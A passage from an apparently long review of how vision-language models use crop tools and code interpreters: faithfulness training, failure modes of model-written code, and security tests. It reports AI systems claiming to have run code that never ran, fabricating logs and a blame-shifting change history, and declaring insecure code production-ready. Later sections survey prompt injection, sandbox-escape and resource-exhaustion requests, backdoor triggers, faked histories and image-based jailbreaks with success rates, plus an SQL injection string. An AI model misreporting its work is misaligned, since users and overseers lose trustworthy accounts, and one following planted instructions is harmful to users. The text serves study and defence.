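| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 55.2 |
| FaithTwI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 |

DeepEyes reported the target as present almost regardless of what the crop showed. Zhao and colleagues repeated its training and tracked how this tendency developed. The model's accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it reported absent targets as present rose from 51.7% to 100%. The researchers infer that questions a model can answer without zooming teach it to ignore the crop, because it gets the reward whether or not it uses the crop.

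CodeV had the opposite fault, although Hou and colleagues had designed its training to make tool use more faithful. They rewarded crops that contained useful evidence, and CodeV evidently learned where to crop but not how to recognise what the crop showed. Its score on their own crop test would not reveal this, because GPT-4o judged the crops and not CodeV's answers about them.

### Training models to make better calls

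CodeV's training combines two rewards:

$$R(\tau) = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\, r_{\text{acc}}(\tau) + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\, r_{\text{tool}}(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is one attempt at a question, $r_{\text{acc}}$ rewards the final answer, $r_{\text{tool}}$ is the average score of the tool's outputs, and the two $\lambda$ values are weights. A judge model scores each output given only the question and that output, not the code or the written reasoning, so CodeV can't earn the reward by persuasively describing a useless crop.

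Hou and colleagues report that CodeV uses tools more faithfully with no loss of accuracy. In later tests by Zhao and colleagues, however, CodeV called its tool on more than 94% of questions and gained at most 3.0 points from it.

For FaithTwI, Zhao and colleagues changed the training questions instead. Before using a question, they had the current version of the model answer it several times with the whole image, and several more times with the correct crop added. They kept the question only if

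$$\text{acc}(I, V^{+}, q) - \text{acc}(I, q) \geq \delta$$

where $I$ is the image, $V^{+}$ is the correct crop, $q$ is the question, acc is the share of correct answers, and $\delta$ is the smallest improvement they accepted. During training the model had to find the crop itself. Because the test used the current model, a question dropped out once the model could answer it without help. They also rewarded correct answers without a call when the model could already answer reliably, and added questions with the evidence hidden, for which the right response was that nobody could tell.

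FaithTwI scored 90.1% on V\*, compared with 78.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from. On the 8K version of HR-Bench, it scored 77.3%, compared with 67.9%. These gains, like CodeVision's, combine the effects of the training and the tool. There is stronger evidence that the model reads its crops better, although it did worse with its own crops than with the controlled ones. When its own crop missed the target, the model still claimed to see the target 18.2% of the time.

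Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026) studied unnecessary calls in another November paper, *R²*. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B several times on every question in seven benchmarks, with and without crop-and-zoom, and sorted the questions by whether the tool helped. The tool clearly helped on at most 12.44% of the questions in any benchmark. On V\*, the model reliably answered 62.8% of the questions with or without it.

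Average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.3% with the tool, but the tool helped on some questions and hurt on others. Accuracy rose from 12.1% to 83.1% on the questions where it helped and fell from 88.6% to 36.1% on those where it hurt. Some of that contrast comes from how the researchers sorted the questions. They used this same model's results, so chance differences between runs would look like effects of the tool.

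The training method adds a small penalty for calls that seem redundant. To find these calls, it measures how likely the model's next piece of reasoning is after the real crop and after random crops. If the reasoning is hardly any more likely after the real crop, the model probably didn't rely on it. The method compares only correct attempts with each other, so a model gains nothing from answering quickly but wrongly. It also penalizes every call on questions the model could reliably answer without the tool.

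Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, this cut tool calls by 12.39%, from 1.13 to 0.99 per question, at about the same average accuracy (68.13% against 67.98%). On the questions where the tool had done harm, accuracy rose by 13.86 points, to 61.45%. Results on individual benchmarks were mixed, and the V\* score fell from 92.2% to 89.0%.

Most of the remaining calls may still be unnecessary. The trained model called the tool about once per question, even when it didn't need to. When Zhao, Wang and Yang penalised every call as redundant, the model made roughly half as many calls as with ordinary training, and average accuracy fell by only about 1.5 points. Accuracy fell more, by about five points, on the questions that benefited from the tool, and it is difficult to teach a model to recognise those questions.

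### Do these results apply to free code?

Most of this evidence concerns crop-and-zoom in open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Few of the tests involve free-form code, and none covers a frontier system such as GPT-6 Astra. Even Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which can write Python, were tested on many questions that they could answer by looking at the image.

Free-form code may well produce different results when the answer has to be computed from the pixels. On CwI-Bench, an interpreter raised GPT-5.6-luna's score by 30 points without extra training, so the gain can't come from practice on similar questions. A model that ignored its programs' output couldn't have made that gain either.

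Researchers could apply some of the same tests to frontier models. The four-term split needs only two sets of answers and a record of the calls. Swapping the returned images requires control over the tool's output, which developers have but outside researchers may not. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* proposes similar swaps for other tools, such as returning text from the wrong part of a page. The equivalent for a code interpreter would be to change the number a program prints and see whether the model's answer changes with it.

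## How does model-written code fail?

A model that relies on its program's output will repeat the program's mistakes. Some failures are obvious because the program returns no answer, while others produce a wrong but plausible number. The table lists four kinds of failure, starting with the easiest to notice.

| Failure | What the model gets back | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| No code run | Nothing | A missing file, or an answer in prose |
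| Crash | An error message | Often just a delay while the model tries again |
| Wrong algorithm | A result, which may look odd if the model checks it | A wrong answer that an expert might question after reading the code |
| Silent fault | A normal-looking result | A normal-looking wrong answer |

The table leaves out programs that work but don't help, such as an image crop that shows nothing useful, and programs that a model writes to cheat on a test. It also assumes that the model honestly reports what happened. If a model claims to have run code that it never ran, the user may have no more warning than with a silent fault.

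### Runs that deliver nothing

A delivery failure is a run that ends without usable output. Luo and colleagues counted these failures in their test of coding agents, which had to answer 500 visual tasks by writing programs that drew videos. A task without a video scored zero. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI each delivered all 500 videos, while the 23 open models each delivered between 0 and 498.

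Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B and Magistral Small never called a tool in 500 attempts. They replied in prose, and some wrote a tool call as text with placeholder code, so nothing ran and no file appeared.

Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Maverick called tools but stopped too early. Qwen3-32B typically wrote the outline of a program and ended the session without running it. Llama 4 Maverick tried to pass the work to a type of helper agent that didn't exist, then gave up. Qwen3-32B delivered 25 videos and Llama 4 Maverick delivered seven.

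Running out of time did much less damage. Qwen3-Coder-Next reached the 30-minute limit on 93 tasks, more than all the other models combined, but it had already saved a video for 91 of them. It delivered 498 videos in total, and its low score of 0.264 came from their poor quality.

Among the open models, scores closely followed the number of videos delivered, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). Some of this correlation comes from the scoring rule, which counts every missing video as zero.

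The number of videos a model delivers can greatly affect its overall score. gpt-oss-20b delivered 148 videos and scored 0.079 overall, or about 0.27 per delivered video. Qwen3-Coder-Next's videos averaged about the same, but it delivered more than three times as many, and its overall score was more than three times as high. A model could also deliver many videos and still score low, as GLM-4.7-Flash did with 470 videos and an overall score of 0.104.

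Among models that reliably produce an output, the number of tool calls is a poor predictor of quality. Codex averaged about three calls per task and GLM-5 averaged 48, yet GLM-5 scored 0.35 lower.

### Crashes

A crash is often the easiest failure to repair because the interpreter returns an error message. A user who sees only the final answer may never learn that the code crashed.

A clear error message may also make a model less likely to invent an answer. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested models on 1,024 questions where a tool always returned something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value the tool's result couldn't support, or declined to answer and cited a made-up policy or limitation. When the tool reported an error, none of the responses were dishonest. When the tool reported success but returned a missing,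 corrupted or outdated value, the rate reached 45.3%.

Those tools looked up information in internal systems and didn't run code, but a program can create the same situation. If a model writes code that catches an error and continues with a default value such as zero or an empty list, as programmers sometimes do, the program doesn't crash and the model receives a value that looks like a real result. Letting the program fail would often be safer.

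### The wrong algorithm

A program can do exactly what its code specifies and still give a wrong answer because the method doesn't suit the problem. In one CwI-Bench task, for example, the second picture is a rotated and shifted copy of the first, and both appear through a circular window surrounded by white. Yang and colleagues added the window to remove the seam in the shifted picture as a shortcut. A program that looks for the seam by finding the sharpest jump in brightness would still print a number, but it might have found the edge of the window instead.

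The answer alone rarely reveals the problem. In one failed run on an ordinary shifted photograph, the model reported a shift of 312 pixels across and 348 down, when the correct values were 370 and 413. In another, it reported 325 and 203 instead of 192 and 290. All four reported values are possible for a picture 512 pixels wide and high, so a user would have no reason to doubt them. Nor could the user tell from them whether the model chose a bad method or carried out a good one incorrectly.

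A model could catch many such errors by shifting the photograph back by the amount it reported and inspecting the result. A correct answer restores the original, so the seam disappears from the middle, while an error of 58 pixels leaves a visible seam.

### A silent fault in one subtraction

A silent fault is a mistake in a program that runs to the end and gives a wrong result without reporting an error. The method may be sound and the mistake may be in a detail, such as how the computer stores a number.

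Take the row of pixels from the earlier example of a shifted image:

36, 40, 20, 24, 28, 32

The correct shift is two, because the seam lies between 40 and 20. Suppose the program subtracts each value from the one before it, then looks for the largest difference.

Image files commonly store brightness as unsigned 8-bit integers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. They can't be negative. If a subtraction would go below zero, the result wraps around to the top of the range, so −1 becomes 255 and −4 becomes 252. In mathematical notation:

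$$(36 - 40) \bmod 256 = 252$$

The whole row then gives these results:

| Subtraction | Ordinary arithmetic | Unsigned 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 36 − 40 | −4 | 252 |
| 40 − 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 − 24 | −4 | 252 |
| 24 − 28 | −4 | 252 |
| 28 − 32 | −4 | 252 |

With ordinary arithmetic, the largest difference is 20, in the second position, and the program correctly reports a shift of two. With unsigned arithmetic, the largest value is 252, which appears four times. Python's usual functions for finding a maximum return the position of the first one, so the program reports a shift of one, with no error message. Ignoring minus signs doesn't help because the wrapped numbers no longer have any.

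The same fault can go unnoticed when the answer happens to be right. If the program subtracts in the other direction, the row gives 4, 236, 4, 4, 4, and the largest value is in the correct position. That version would fail on a row that gets darker from left to right, but a developer who tested it on a single picture might conclude that it worked.

In a photograph, the fault can hide the seam completely. Brightness rises about as often as it falls, so when the program sums the wrapped differences over hundreds of rows, every column gets roughly the same total.

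The fix is to convert the pixels to a number type that allows negative values before subtracting, which takes only a few extra characters of code. Finding the fault is harder. Yang and colleagues recommend drawing intermediate results as well as printing them. In a bar chart of this row's differences, the correct code produces one tall bar, while the faulty code produces four tall bars and one short one.

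The researchers also mention off-by-one errors. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, so the second difference is at position 1, and a program that doesn't add one will report a shift of one instead of two. An error of one pixel would still count as correct on CwI-Bench's shifted photographs, but the same mistake would make the whole answer wrong on a question that asks for the numbers of the odd cells in a grid.

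### Rereading a failed run or running it again

Rereading a failed program can reveal that the model chose the wrong method, but it is less likely to reveal an error caused by subtracting unsigned integers, because the line looks correct and the output may not show the data type. To find that error, someone has to rerun the program and inspect values it didn't print.

Yang and colleagues built a repair loop that uses both approaches. For each type of task, the model first attempts 60 practice questions. It then rereads some of its failures and successes, including the code, printed output, images and correct answers, and writes procedures for future attempts. It keeps up to six, each at most 250 words long. Every procedure covers when to use it, what steps to follow and which intermediate result to draw as a check.

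After five rounds in a row without improvement, the model reruns its failed programs. The software loads the pictures, the old code, and the wrong and correct answers into a sandbox. The model has up to ten steps to print values, check number types, draw intermediate images and try corrections. Its instructions require it to show that a correction produces the right answer in at least two failed cases before it changes a procedure.

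The loop adds the finished procedures to the prompt rather than retraining the model, and only if they raise accuracy by at least three points on 50 separate validation questions. On the test questions, GPT-5.6-luna's score rose from 43.0% with an interpreter alone to 66.6% with the procedures, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 32.6% to 55.9%.

The gains varied widely by task. Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 44% to 100% on single shifted photographs, but only from 22% to 33% on jigsaws. On a task about the colour of a translucent film, its score fell from 39% to 29%, even though the procedures had passed the validation check.

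To measure how much rerunning the failed programs contributed, the researchers replaced that step with more rounds of rereading on all 30 tasks, with three runs of each. Qwen3.5-27B's average gain on the validation questions fell from 19.7 points to 13.8, so rereading alone produced about 70% of the gain.

Running the programs again helped most on tasks that involve reversing a transformation, such as a shift or a rotation, where the average gain was 20.2 points with rerunning and 7.3 without it. On perception tasks, rereading alone gained slightly more, 20.7 points compared with 17.3 when the programs were also rerun. Yang and colleagues explain that the sandbox sessions replaced rounds of rereading that would have been more useful.

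The comparison may slightly overstate the value of running code again. A sandbox session can take ten steps, while rereading uses one model call, so some of the benefit may come from the extra work. But we would expect the large difference on transformations if those programs often contain faults that never appear in their output.

A good procedure can also fail when another model uses it. Procedures written by GPT-5.6-luna raised Qwen3.5-27B's score to 40.3%, compared with 55.9% when it used its own. The researchers think the stronger model's procedures require more programming skill, so steps that the stronger model carries out correctly fail without warning in a weaker model's code.

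The loop needs 110 correct answers to learn from for each type of task. Without them, the model couldn't distinguish a repaired program from one with a new error. VisualCoding, the system from Liu and colleagues, has the same requirement.

Someone with a single new picture usually has no known answer to check a program against, but can sometimes create one. A user could test a program that measures shifts by moving another photograph 50 pixels and checking that the program reports 50. CwI-Bench makes its questions in essentially this way. The method wouldn't work for counting the buildings in a satellite image, because somebody would have to count them first.

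### Package names that don't exist

When a model writes a program, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. Packages are collections of ready-made code that anyone can download, and Python programs often depend on them. Most Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from one called npm.

If a package name is unregistered, the installation fails with an error, and the model or user can correct the name. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name on either registry. An attacker can ask models for code, collect the names they invent and upload malicious packages under those names. A developer who later follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

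*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measures how often five models invent package names. In April 2026, Churilov collected almost 200,000 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In November, he checked the names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart.

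In Churilov's test, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model, and 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented name. Spracklen and colleagues had earlier used the same prompts and found that commercial models invented 5.2% on average and open models 21.7%, with the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, at 3.59%. Open models may have improved considerably since then, but Churilov tested only one, DeepSeek V3.2, which invented 4.8%. The best commercial model in his test did no better than GPT-4 Turbo had in 2024.

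All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models with one malicious package. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of his study would cost about $1,160.

So far, attackers seem to have used few of these names. Churilov's list was public by accident for six months, which let him compare published names with unpublished ones. About 1% of each group appeared on a registry in that time. However, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed, and someone uploaded malware under another name after his test.

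Checking that a package exists doesn't show that it's safe. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. The share could be different for larger models, and some of the paper's prompts were deliberate bait. Churilov counted a name as real if its package existed before the model suggested it, so his figures may leave out some risky suggestions.

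A user can also introduce a false package name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request to use an npm package called dotenv-vault-lite, which doesn't exist. Of 17 models, 16 complied. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a usage example, a list of options and a tip about keeping passwords and similar settings private.

MiniMax-M3, which invented packages least often in that study, made a similar mistake with a nonexistent package for removing dangerous code from user-submitted text. It described the package as a Microsoft library, which would give a developer less reason to check it.

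### Security flaws in code that works

A program can give correct results in every ordinary test and still be unsafe. A common example is SQL injection, where an attacker enters part of a database command into a form and the program runs it. Suppose a program looks up a customer by placing whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks:

`name = '...'`

If the visitor types Maria, the database returns Maria's record. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes:

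`name = '' OR '1'='1'`

This is true for every customer, so the database returns all the records. Developers usually prevent this by sending the visitor's text separately from the command, so that the database never treats it as an instruction. A developer who tests the form only with ordinary names won't notice any difference between the safe and unsafe versions.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of incidents involving coding assistants, describes an agent that called its code ready for production although the code contained 16 high-severity SQL injection flaws. The study classifies this as false assurance, where an assistant presents a flawed or untested solution so confidently that it discourages the user from checking. It counts 50 such incidents. Because the study covers only incidents, it can't show how often models write insecure code.

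The danger of a security flaw also depends on how the code is used. A short program that measures one photograph and is then deleted with its sandbox has no visitors who could exploit a flaw. The same kind of flaw is much more serious if a developer puts the program on a website with a customer database.

### Claims to have run code

Sometimes a model presents an answer as the output of a program that never ran. Tong and colleagues found that models are far less accurate when they trace a program in text than when Python runs it, so a false claim that code ran can make an answer look more reliable than it is.

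*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched the responses of eight model configurations for claims that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 responses. Two automated reviewers judged each one, and two experts then read the ten marked as false, along with the code that had actually run, and confirmed that all ten were false. The search relied on wording and didn't cover the models' reasoning traces, so it probably missed some cases. The study shows that models make these false claims, but it doesn't estimate how often.

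The software around a model can contribute to the problem. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs by 13 models that ended in a wrong answer. The share of these runs with invented tool use ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

In that test, a model was supposed to request a tool, wait for the result and then answer. But the software didn't stop the model after the request, so the model could go on to write a final answer in the same response. The software then accepted that answer, which gave the model's prediction of the tool's result, and ended the run without calling the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 wrong runs in which a commercial model made no tool call.

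Changing the software can therefore help. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs with this software and in 93.5% with its built-in format for tool calls. Several models in the study are old, and newer ones may have different rates.

Instructions may also affect how often models respond dishonestly. Sethi and colleagues found dishonest responses in 10.17% of cases with a neutral prompt and 24.67% with the standard prompt from CrewAI, a framework for building agents. None of the nine frameworks they examined told the model what to do when a tool fails. After comparing several defensive prompts, they concluded that the important thing missing was a named failure state, an explicit way for the model to report that the tool returned nothing usable.

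Some assistants also invent evidence. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* lists 86 incidents where an assistant claimed without evidence to have done or investigated something, and 53 where it produced fake logs or data. In one incident, an agent caused a crash and made up a history of code changes that shifted the blame. A user who asks such an assistant for proof may get more invented text.

The interpreter's log is better evidence of what ran than the model's account, because the software writes the log. Developers can automatically check the model's claims against the code that ran and its output. Users can do the same by hand in products that display the code. If an answer mentions a calculation that isn't in the log, they should treat the result as the model's estimate.

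## Can an attacker make a model run harmful code?

The faults described so far were accidents, but an attacker can try to make a model write harmful code. The attacker may be a user who asks for such code, or an outsider who plants instructions in a file, web page or image that the model processes.

### The malicious user and the outsider

A malicious user can type a request into the chat, and the model can refuse it. An outsider can hide instructions in a web page or spreadsheet, which the model follows when an innocent user asks it to summarise the page or analyse the spreadsheet. This is prompt injection, and according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), it requires no access to the conversation between the user and the model. Some researchers also use the term for a user's own attempts to override a developer's rules.

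In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) compare prompt injection to SQL injection, because both mix trusted instructions with untrusted data. In one of their examples, a user asks a model to review a candidate's CV, and the CV contains an instruction to review it favourably. A text-only model would write a biased review, but a coding agent has more ways to do harm. According to *SkillShield* (2026), a successful injection can make it delete files, raise its own privileges or install a backdoor, which is a hidden way back into the system.

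### What execution adds

A text-only model can write a harmful program, but a person has to run it. A malicious user could do that on their own computer, so an interpreter mainly gives them access to someone else's machine. An outside attacker no longer has to trick a person into running the program, because a model with an interpreter can run it.

| What is at risk | From a malicious user | From an outsider |
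|---|---|---|
| Data | The host's files and, if isolation fails, other customers' files | The user's files and passwords |
| Computing resources | The host's processor time, memory and disk space | The same, or those of the user's own computer |
| Other systems | Attacks that appear to come from the host | Anything the user's account or network can reach |

How much harm an attacker can do depends heavily on where the code runs. A temporary sandbox that holds one uploaded photograph contains little worth stealing, while an agent on a developer's laptop may be able to read passwords and change company code.

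*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) separates whether an attacker can persuade a model to take an action from whether the surrounding system allows it. An attacker who persuades the model gains nothing if the system blocks the action. Some of the tests below measure only whether the model is persuaded.

### Requests to attack the interpreter

Bhatt and colleagues at Meta wrote 500 requests to misuse an interpreter, 100 in each of five categories: breaking out of the sandbox, gaining higher privileges, attacking other systems, keeping control of a machine after breaking in, and deceiving people through messages. Models complied with 35% of the requests on average, with rates ranging from 13% to 47%.

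The test used a judge model to decide whether each response complied and did not run any of the code, which kept it safe, cheap and easy to repeat. But a program written to escape a sandbox may not succeed, so the 35% measures how often the models complied, not how much damage they could do. The models, which included GPT-4 and Code Llama, are also old.

Three months later, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) used the same requests to test Meta's Llama 3 405B. The model produced malicious code 1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for GPT-4 Turbo, which had its developer's additional safeguards. Adding Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters requests and responses, reduced Llama 3's rate to zero.

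These low rates are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Meta developed the test, the model and the filter, and it trained the filter to recognise this kind of abuse. The test also used single requests, with no attempts to get around a refusal. Wan and colleagues expect real attackers to find ways past both the model and the filter.

*RedCode* (2024) describes a test in which agents ran the code. The test has 4,050 prompts, written in Python, Bash (a language for operating-system commands) or ordinary words. The agents worked inside Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, and scripts checked what they had done. Another 160 prompts asked for malware. Rashidi reports that the test covered 19 models and that agents refused risky operating-system actions more readily than code with subtle bugs. This suggests that they are better at recognising requests that look dangerous than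 code that is dangerous but doesn't look it.

A follow-up, *RedCodeAgent* (2025), automated the attacks and reported high success rates against several coding agents. People also checked the malware that a judge model had counted as successful. Most of it contained fairly complete malicious code, but the judge had also counted fragments and outlines that wouldn't work.

### Using up the host's resources

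A program can do harm without stealing anything or escaping its sandbox. If it runs for too long or fills the memory or disk, it costs the host money and may slow the service for others. In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) tested seven OpenAI and Google models in the companies' own interpreters with 1,260 requests for such programs. The heavy workload was explicit in 60 requests. The other 1,200 paired each of 60 innocent-looking tasks with each of 20 cover stories, such as a need to calibrate a system.

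GPT-4.1 then sorted the results into six outcomes. The table shows the percentage of results for three of them. In the other three, the tested model suggested something safer, asked a question or wrote code that didn't do the task.

| Model | Refused | Carried out | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6 | 16.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0 | 20.3 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8 | 19.8 | 65.1 |
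| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0 | 40.5 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6 | 38.2 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5 | 43.7 | 17.0 |
| o4-mini | 7.1 | 70.2 | 12.2 |

Chua treats a timeout as a sign of possible resource exhaustion, but it can also mean that the host's protection worked. Google stopped programs after 30 seconds, which probably explains many of the Gemini timeouts. Chua also gives the test's own time limit as five minutes in one place and three in another.

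It isn't clear that the models should have refused more often, because an engineer may have a good reason to run a heavy program for two minutes. Chua also kept the requests within the normal limits of such interpreters, for example 1 to 2 gigabytes of memory, so a request counted as "carried out" didn't necessarily harm the host. A fixed limit on time and memory would stop an attacker without requiring the model to guess the user's motives.

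Chua also concludes that the cover stories weakened the models' defences. But Gemini 2.0 Flash showed little defence even without them, refusing none of the 60 undisguised requests. It carried out 25.0% of those and 16.0% of the disguised ones, although the disguised ones timed out more often.

### Harmful logic in words

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, February 2026) reports the most detailed of these tests. It combined 25 risk scenarios from RedCode with four attack routes and three ways of phrasing the request. With 30 cases per scenario and six models, this made 54,000 tests, and another 3,000 compared two interpreters. The code ran in Docker, and automatic checks looked for changed files and new processes. Such checks matter because a model can refuse in words and still run the code.

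In one attack, the user asked directly for the harmful action. In another, the attacker tampered with the model's code or its tools' output. In a third, the attacker faked a conversation history in which the model had already complied and been praised. In the last, the attacker added a backdoor to the developer's instructions so that a trigger word set off the harmful action. Most outsiders couldn't fake a history or change a developer's instructions.

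The phrasing also varied. An ordinary instruction stated the goal, a description explained the program step by step in words, and a snippet contained the code itself. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack route | Ordinary instruction | Description in words | Code snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 59.0 | 75.5 | 54.1 |
| Tampered code or output | 71.7 | 75.9 | 64.2 |
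| Faked history | 74.4 | 75.4 | 61.0 |
| Backdoor | 17.4 | 23.3 | 14.4 |
| Average | 55.6 | 62.5 | 48.4 |

Ba and colleagues call this a "natural language disguise". A filter that searches for forbidden commands finds none in a description, and the model may then write a version of the program that the filter doesn't recognise. Models also refused only 8.4% of descriptions, compared with 14.0% of snippets.

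The filter can't be the whole explanation, because three of the six models ran on an interpreter that had no filter. Descriptions may also succeed more often because they tell the model how to write the program, which would help a weak model produce working code. Their advantage over ordinary instructions was 16.5 points for direct requests, but between one and six points for the other routes. GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't fit the pattern, since 90.0% of attacks succeeded when users directly gave it harmful snippets.

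Some of the scenarios also involve actions that a legitimate user might request. In one, the agent only has to list the files in a folder, so a high success rate there doesn't necessarily mean the agent should have refused.

### The interpreter's design and the model's training

Ba and colleagues used two interpreters. OpenCodeInterpreter scans code for forbidden operations, then runs it in a sandbox. Open Interpreter gives the model direct access to the computer's command line and relies on the model to refuse harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent for ordinary instructions. The first three models were trained specifically for OpenCodeInterpreter.

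| Model | Interpreter | Direct request | Tampered code or output | Faked history | Backdoor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-13B | OpenCodeInterpreter | 55.3 | 78.8 | 74.0 | 2.4 | 52.6 |
| CL-7B | OpenCodeInterpreter | 54.3 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 0.4 | 51.4 |
| DS-6.7B | OpenCodeInterpreter | 50.4 | 79.1 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 49.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | OpenCodeInterpreter | 62.0 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
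| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Open Interpreter | 67.5 | 69.6 | 87.1 | 28.5 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | Open Interpreter | 70.3 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 59.3 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | Open Interpreter | 56.3 | 58.3 | 63.6 | 13.7 | 48.0 |

They conclude that a secure design provides a minimum level of safety and that models trained for safety add more. GPT-3.5-Turbo ran on both interpreters, so its results are the clearest evidence about design. The more secure interpreter lowered its average by only 3.2 points. Attacks with a faked history succeeded much less often, but tampering and backdoors succeeded somewhat more often.

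The evidence for specialised training is weaker. On OpenCodeInterpreter, the three specialised models averaged 7 to 11 points below GPT-3.5-Turbo, but only because of the backdoor attacks. Without those, they averaged 66% to 69%, compared with 67% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ba and colleagues say the smaller models resisted the backdoor because they couldn't follow its logic, which is a protection that a more capable model would lose.

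GPT-5-mini had the lowest average of all on the interpreter without protection, mainly because it refused 22.5% of the attacks. Training a model to refuse therefore seems to have helped at least as much as the interpreter's design, though nearly half of the attacks still succeeded. Ba and colleagues didn't test GPT-5-mini on the more secure interpreter, so their results don't show how well the two defences work together.

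The tampering results are also a poor estimate of how often a malicious file would hijack a model, because only one of the two methods resembles an ordinary prompt injection. In that method, used on Open Interpreter, the researchers planted harmful code in a tool's output, and the model had to write it out again. On OpenCodeInterpreter, they replaced the model's code with harmful code just before it ran, so the model had no chance to refuse.

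### How often does prompt injection succeed?

A public competition gives better evidence about outsiders. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports more than 271,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, in tasks that included coding and operating a computer. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met conditions for concealing it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

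The participants could see the whole conversation, which an outsider usually can't. On the other hand, an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For the most resistant model, with $p = 0.005$, an attacker who made two hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an idea that fails once will often fail again, but a low success rate per attempt still offers limited protection.

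A model's resistance to attack depended more on how its developer trained it than on how capable it was. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on many others, with success rates of 44% to 81%, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

The *Systematic Survey* cites a much higher figure, 50% to 80%, from a study of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Much of the gap may come from how attacks were chosen and counted. The competition's rate includes every failed experiment, and an attack had to be concealed to count as a success. A study that uses attacks already known to work would find a higher rate.

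Attackers have also broken into commercial coding agents under realistic conditions. Rashidi describes a category for these agents at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest. Entrants had to start from something like a web page, code repository or media file, use the agent in an ordinary way, and cross a security boundary. Getting the model to say something forbidden didn't count. Entrants demonstrated flaws in all three target products: Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor.

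### Instructions carried in pictures

Vision-language models can read text in images, so an outsider can also put instructions there. Until recently, this worked much less well than planting them in text. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier methods on current commercial models. An attack counted as a success only if it produced an exact harmful result, such as a working tool call with the attacker's chosen settings, while the user was asking for something unrelated. Methods that used visible text succeeded at most 18% of the time. Methods that calculated an image using one model and then tried it on another never succeeded.

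Attacks that rely on nearly invisible changes to an image are particularly unreliable. *VisInject* (2026) reports 19 confirmed or partial injections in 6,615 tests, or about 0.3%. In one, a small open model was asked to extract the contents of a screenshot of code, but it described a web browser and included the attacker's web address.

Chen and colleagues' own method did far better, producing a harmful tool call at least 47% of the time on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than 82% of the time on three open models. These rates are for repeated attempts, in which another model revised the attack after each failure. With a single attempt, the average rate for tool calls was 31.7%. An attacker who can't test images on the target model in advance would probably do worse, although some successful images also worked on other models.

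### Why safety training on text may not cover images

Developers mostly use text to train models to refuse harmful requests. A picture reaches the model through its vision component, so the model may not refuse a harmful request in an image even if it would refuse the same request in text. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compared image and text versions of several attacks on six models. In these tests, the user is the attacker, and the image disguises a forbidden request.

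When requests were encoded in symbols, the image version succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 on 40.9% of requests within five attempts, compared with 10.7% for the text version. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two versions did about equally well, at 14.5% for images and 15.1% for text. Riddles worked better as text on all five models with reported results for both versions, perhaps because models often misunderstood the pictures. The evidence supports a gap between text and images for some models and attacks, but it doesn't establish a general weakness to images. Three models judged the responses by majority vote, and no code was run.

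The researchers also looked inside a small open model for an explanation. Replacing a dangerous object in a picture with a harmless one weakened the internal activity associated with refusal, but the dangerous meaning was still detectable. They describe this work as preliminary.

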